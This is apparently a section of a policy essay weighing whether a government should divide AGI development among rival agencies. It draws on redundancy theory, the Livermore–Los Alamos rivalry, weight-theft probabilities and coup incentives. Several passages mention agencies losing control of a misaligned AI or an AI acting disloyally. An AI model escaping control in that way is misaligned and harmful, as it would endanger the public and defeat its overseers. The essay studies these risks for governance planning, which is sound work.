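The closest existing analysis concerns companies rather than agencies. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) compares a single centralised project with several competing ones. Rival agencies would fall somewhere in between, because they would compete but belong to the same government.

Competing projects have a reason to move fast and neglect safety. A merger would reduce this pressure, although teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain separate projects. Forethought adds that competition can also improve safety, because companies examine their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Secret agencies would publish little and have no customers, but they would still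 have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

A project's lead affects how much time it can spend on safety. A project six months ahead can stop for five months to test its system and still finish first. If two agencies are a month apart, the leader can stop for only a few weeks.

Merging American projects would also pool their chips and might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time for a pause. But Forethought points out that China might centralise in response, and that bureaucracy and weaker innovation could slow the American project. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

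Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. Two agencies of one government should find this dilemma easier to solve, because the president or Congress can inspect both and tell both to wait. However, a government that divides its project to prevent a coup wants the agencies to be wary of each other, so each may suspect the other of continuing in secret.

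Division's effect on the theft of model weights is also uncertain. A single project gives thieves fewer security systems to break into and has more money to spend on security. But it is a more tempting target, and a very large project has many people and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill and a strong motive. Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the worst-protected one, and that with several projects more people would know secrets they could leak. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to keep their weights from a determined state without government help. Rival agencies would at least have that help from the start.

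Forethought thinks centralising AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it is very unsure. Competitors have the expertise to expose a project's misconduct, and a single project would have no Western competitors. It would also be closer to the president than several projects would be, since they would have to share the president's attention. A government could impose checks and balances on a single project, but it could abandon them later more easily than it could create new competitors. Rival agencies would restore some competition, but they would all remain close to the president.

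This conclusion depends on how one ranks the dangers. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Critics who think it is higher worry more about whether anyone can control an AI system than about who owns it. One critic compared each new project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs. If each project has a 5% chance of building one, three independent projects have a 14% chance of building at least one. To bring the total back to 5%, each project would have to cut its risk to 1.7%, with fewer people and chips than a single project would have.

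### Fewer experts and more copies

An example with invented figures shows how division could reduce safety research. Suppose a country has 60 experts at finding dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and any AGI project, whatever its size, needs ten of them for routine checks. A single project would have 50 left for research. Three agencies with 20 experts each would have ten left apiece, or 30 in total. The country would have 40% fewer safety researchers, and no agency could take on a problem that needs 25 people working together.

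The country also has 900,000 chips, which together can train a frontier model in 100 days. An agency with a third of the chips needs 300 days to train the same model, if training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. The agencies could pool their chips and train one model in 100 days, but any flaw in it would affect all three agencies. If they want models different enough to check one another, they have to train three, which takes three times as much computing.

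Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Suppose each site has an independent 3% chance of theft each year. The last row of the table assumes that thieves already have the encrypted file and need only the key.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the weights in a year |
|---|---|
| One project with one site | 3% |
| Three agencies with one site each | 8.7% |
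| Three agencies with two sites each | 16.7% |
| Key split among three agencies, any two of which can rebuild it | 0.3% |

To bring the total risk back to 3%, three agencies with one site each would have to cut the risk at each site to about 1%, with a third of the security staff each. Giving each agency a different model would not help much, because a thief needs only one of them. But a single project would be no safer than the three agencies if it attracted attacks serious enough to raise its risk to 9%.

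The split key does not protect weights while they are in use. Even so, a shared-veto design can make theft harder, whereas a rival-systems design usually makes it easier.

Forethought suggests making the leading project sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Applied to rival agencies, this rule would limit one agency's lead over the others, but it would also create more copies of the weights to guard.

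### Landau, Sagan and the value of a backup

Duplication can also make organisations more reliable. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a classic 1969 article on the subject with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have so many backups.

Landau objected to reformers who treated any overlap between public offices as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) explains that his argument draws on John von Neumann, who showed that a few extra parts can greatly reduce the chance of failure. Two independent offices that each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time will both miss it only 1% of the time. If each step in a 100-step process works 99% of the time and has no backup, the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time.

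According to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also argued that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon paid more than $400 million each on average. It was not clear that a launch could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX built a competing rocket.

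These gains depend on backups failing independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines this assumption in aviation. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic systems when its tail engine broke apart, although engineers had considered losing all three impossible.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that backups can make a system less safe. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but any engine can catch fire and destroy the plane. If each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of a fatal fire, the chance of a crash is about 1.1% with one engine, 0.21% with two and 0.30% with three.

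Adding a second agency makes it more likely that at least one will build a working AI, but also that at least one will lose control of its AI and cause a disaster.

Sagan's other objections are that people who have backups may leave the work to each other, as in his model of nuclear guards, or take more risks because they feel protected. For example, the head of an AI agency might approve a doubtful training run, believing that another agency's monitor would catch any problem.

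Ghaffarzadegan modelled these effects in a growing guard force. In the simulation, managers hired more guards than they could properly supervise, and infiltrators got in. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the target, so the managers hired still more guards, which made things worse. Shirking increased the damage. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it made the force more vulnerable to infiltrators.

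The simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions, but there is little evidence on how strong the effects are. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and had made them both realise that good empirical work was lacking. Bunn had suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. AI agencies could run similar exercises in which a team tries to copy the weights or get an unauthorised order past the reviewers.

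According to Blanken and Lepore, a second independent unit is worth its cost when p(1 − p)V is greater than C, where p is each unit's probability of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost of a unit. The second unit must therefore cost less than 24% of V if p is 60%, and less than about 5% of V if p is 95%.

The rule assumes that a failed unit wastes only the money spent on it. That is roughly true of a second audit that finds nothing, but a second agency that loses control of an AGI system can do harm beyond its own budget. Duplicating auditors is therefore much safer for a government than duplicating the systems they audit.

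Simple formulas also leave out how agencies respond to each other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) criticised earlier research for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, when adding a second agency might make the first work harder or let it relax. The history of the American nuclear weapons laboratories offers some evidence that a second agency can make the first work harder.

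### Livermore and Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller called for a second laboratory to compete with Los Alamos and speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, resisted until Teller won over the Air Force and other allies.

Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, gives another reason why the commission changed its mind. The University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley had young physicists with experience of nuclear testing, and a site at Livermore, a former naval air station about 40 miles away. Los Alamos had been short of staff for its hydrogen bomb programme in 1950, so a rival that took its people could have done real harm, but Livermore could draw on Berkeley's physicists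 instead.

The laboratory opened in September 1952 with a staff of 123, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). The first designs it tested, in 1953 and 1954, produced such small explosions that some observers called them "fizzles". It had more success in 1955, and in June 1957 the Navy chose it to develop the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. The Navy received the first 16 warheads in July 1960. By the end of the decade, most of the warheads in the country's strategic stockpile were Livermore designs.

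Teller recalled that Los Alamos representatives told the Navy a small one-megaton warhead for Polaris was impossible, and that he promised one within five years. Blanken and Lepore use this story to show how a rival laboratory can help officials who cannot judge scientific claims themselves. The officials can compare what the two laboratories produce and reward the better one.

The story supports Landau's view that duplication exposes mistakes, but Teller was not a neutral witness, and Science & Technology Review is Livermore's own magazine. Nor can anyone know what Los Alamos would have achieved with Livermore's money.

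The laboratories' reviews of each other's work had mixed results. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists judged Los Alamos's W88 warhead unsafe and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reports that they were wrong and that Los Alamos took the judgment as an insult. But it also quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson as saying that the best way to learn what is wrong with a big Livermore project is to ask people at Los Alamos. Rivals have good reason to look for each other's faults, but they also have some reason to exaggerate what they find. In a divided AGI project, a false report that another agency's AI was disloyal could start a dangerous confrontation.

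Competition was expensive. Livermore planned to spend $600,000 in its first year, but by 1958 it had 3,000 employees and an annual budget of $55 million. Some of the money went to things the country didn't end up needing. For example, Livermore developed a nuclear ramjet engine for the Air Force, and the Pentagon cancelled the project a week after the prototype passed its first tests. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, notes that Congress supported the competition but that there was also an informal mandate against duplicating work.

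Livermore was not an attempt at coup-proofing. The University of California managed both laboratories for the same commission, and neither had the job of resisting the other. Blanken and Lepore treat political reliability as a separate reason for duplication, citing the Waffen-SS, which Hitler built up as a parallel army because he distrusted his generals. The American laboratories competed over designs and budgets, so their history is weak evidence of how well they would have worked if each had feared an attack by the other.

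Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies can mislead AI policy. One important difference is that a thief who copies a warhead design still has to obtain plutonium or uranium and build the weapon, while a thief who copies model weights needs only suitable computers to run them. A second AGI laboratory would therefore probably add more to the risk of theft than Livermore did.

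### The danger of founding a rival

Founding a second AGI agency might provoke the first to attempt a coup, just as creating new security forces seems to provoke coups by armies, though this too is an argument by analogy.

Suppose the head of the only AGI agency values keeping its monopoly at 8 and sharing power with a new agency at 5. A successful seizure of power is worth 10 and a failed one 0, so an attempt with a 60% chance of success is worth 6. The head therefore stays loyal while expecting the monopoly to last. When Congress announces a second agency, loyalty is worth only 5, and the head does better by attempting a seizure before the new agency is ready.

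Founding the second agency earlier could avoid this. While the first agency's AI is weak, a seizure might have only a 10% chance of success, so an attempt is worth only 1 to the head, who accepts the rival instead. In this example, the announcement provokes a seizure only when the chance of success is between 50% and 80%. Below 50% the head accepts the rival, and above 80% the head would attempt a seizure even without one. The real thresholds would depend on the people involved and what they stood to lose.

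A government may find it hard to know how early to announce the rival agency. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers, so the government might announce the rival just after the first agency's AI had become strong enough for a coup. An agency that wanted to keep its monopoly would also have a reason to understate what its AI could do.

Founding the second agency early also has drawbacks. The country pays for two agencies for longer, perhaps before it has enough experts to staff one properly. The newer agency may also fall behind and be unable to resist when it needs to. Even if the first agency never considers a coup, it can hold its rival back by refusing to release staff and chips, or by arguing that nobody else can keep the weights safe.

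The United States could avoid some of this danger because several American companies already have competing frontier systems, which a national project could keep separate from the start. If the government merged them first and tried to divide them later, it would face a powerful incumbent with a monopoly to defend.

### Which costs are avoidable

Some drawbacks would remain even if the agencies trusted each other completely. Each agency needs its own guards and safety staff, and agencies that want different models have to train them separately. In a rival-systems design, the agencies also hold more copies of the weights. A government can reduce these drawbacks by having fewer agencies or by giving them a shared veto over a single system, but the agencies then lose some or all of their ability to resist one another.

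Distrust leads to further duplication. The US Marine Corps has about 20 squadrons of attack aircraft, although the Air Force could in principle support its troops. Blanken and Lepore trace this to the Second World War and the Korean War, when the Marines felt that other services' pilots did not prioritize their ground operations. An AI agency that expects others to withhold chips or security fixes in a crisis will also want its own source of them. Rival agencies need some of this independence, because an agency cannot resist a rival that controls its electricity. But they gain no protection from hiding known flaws in software that all of them use.

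Reporting rules could prevent some of that secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a specified list. Staff who disagreed with their superiors about a risk could have a representative argue their case without naming them.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. This is evidence that a government can make separate agencies share urgent information quickly, though the danger there came from abroad, and no agency had to report its own mistakes.

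Rival agencies would have to warn each other, as well as the president, about flaws in their models. An agency that learns of a flaw in a rival's model could exploit it before the rival repairs it. A neutral office could collect the reports and warn only the agencies whose systems had the flaw. It could also vet staff for every agency under common rules, which would give directors less opportunity to hire their own followers.

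Joint safety research is harder to arrange between rival agencies, because contact between their staff could also help them plot a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a single project should have separate teams pursue different approaches to safety and meet regularly to discuss their results. Rival agencies could do the same while keeping their weights and chains of command separate. This would weaken protection against a coup only slightly if resistance to a coup matters more than obstacles to coordinating one, as it did in De Bruin's cases.
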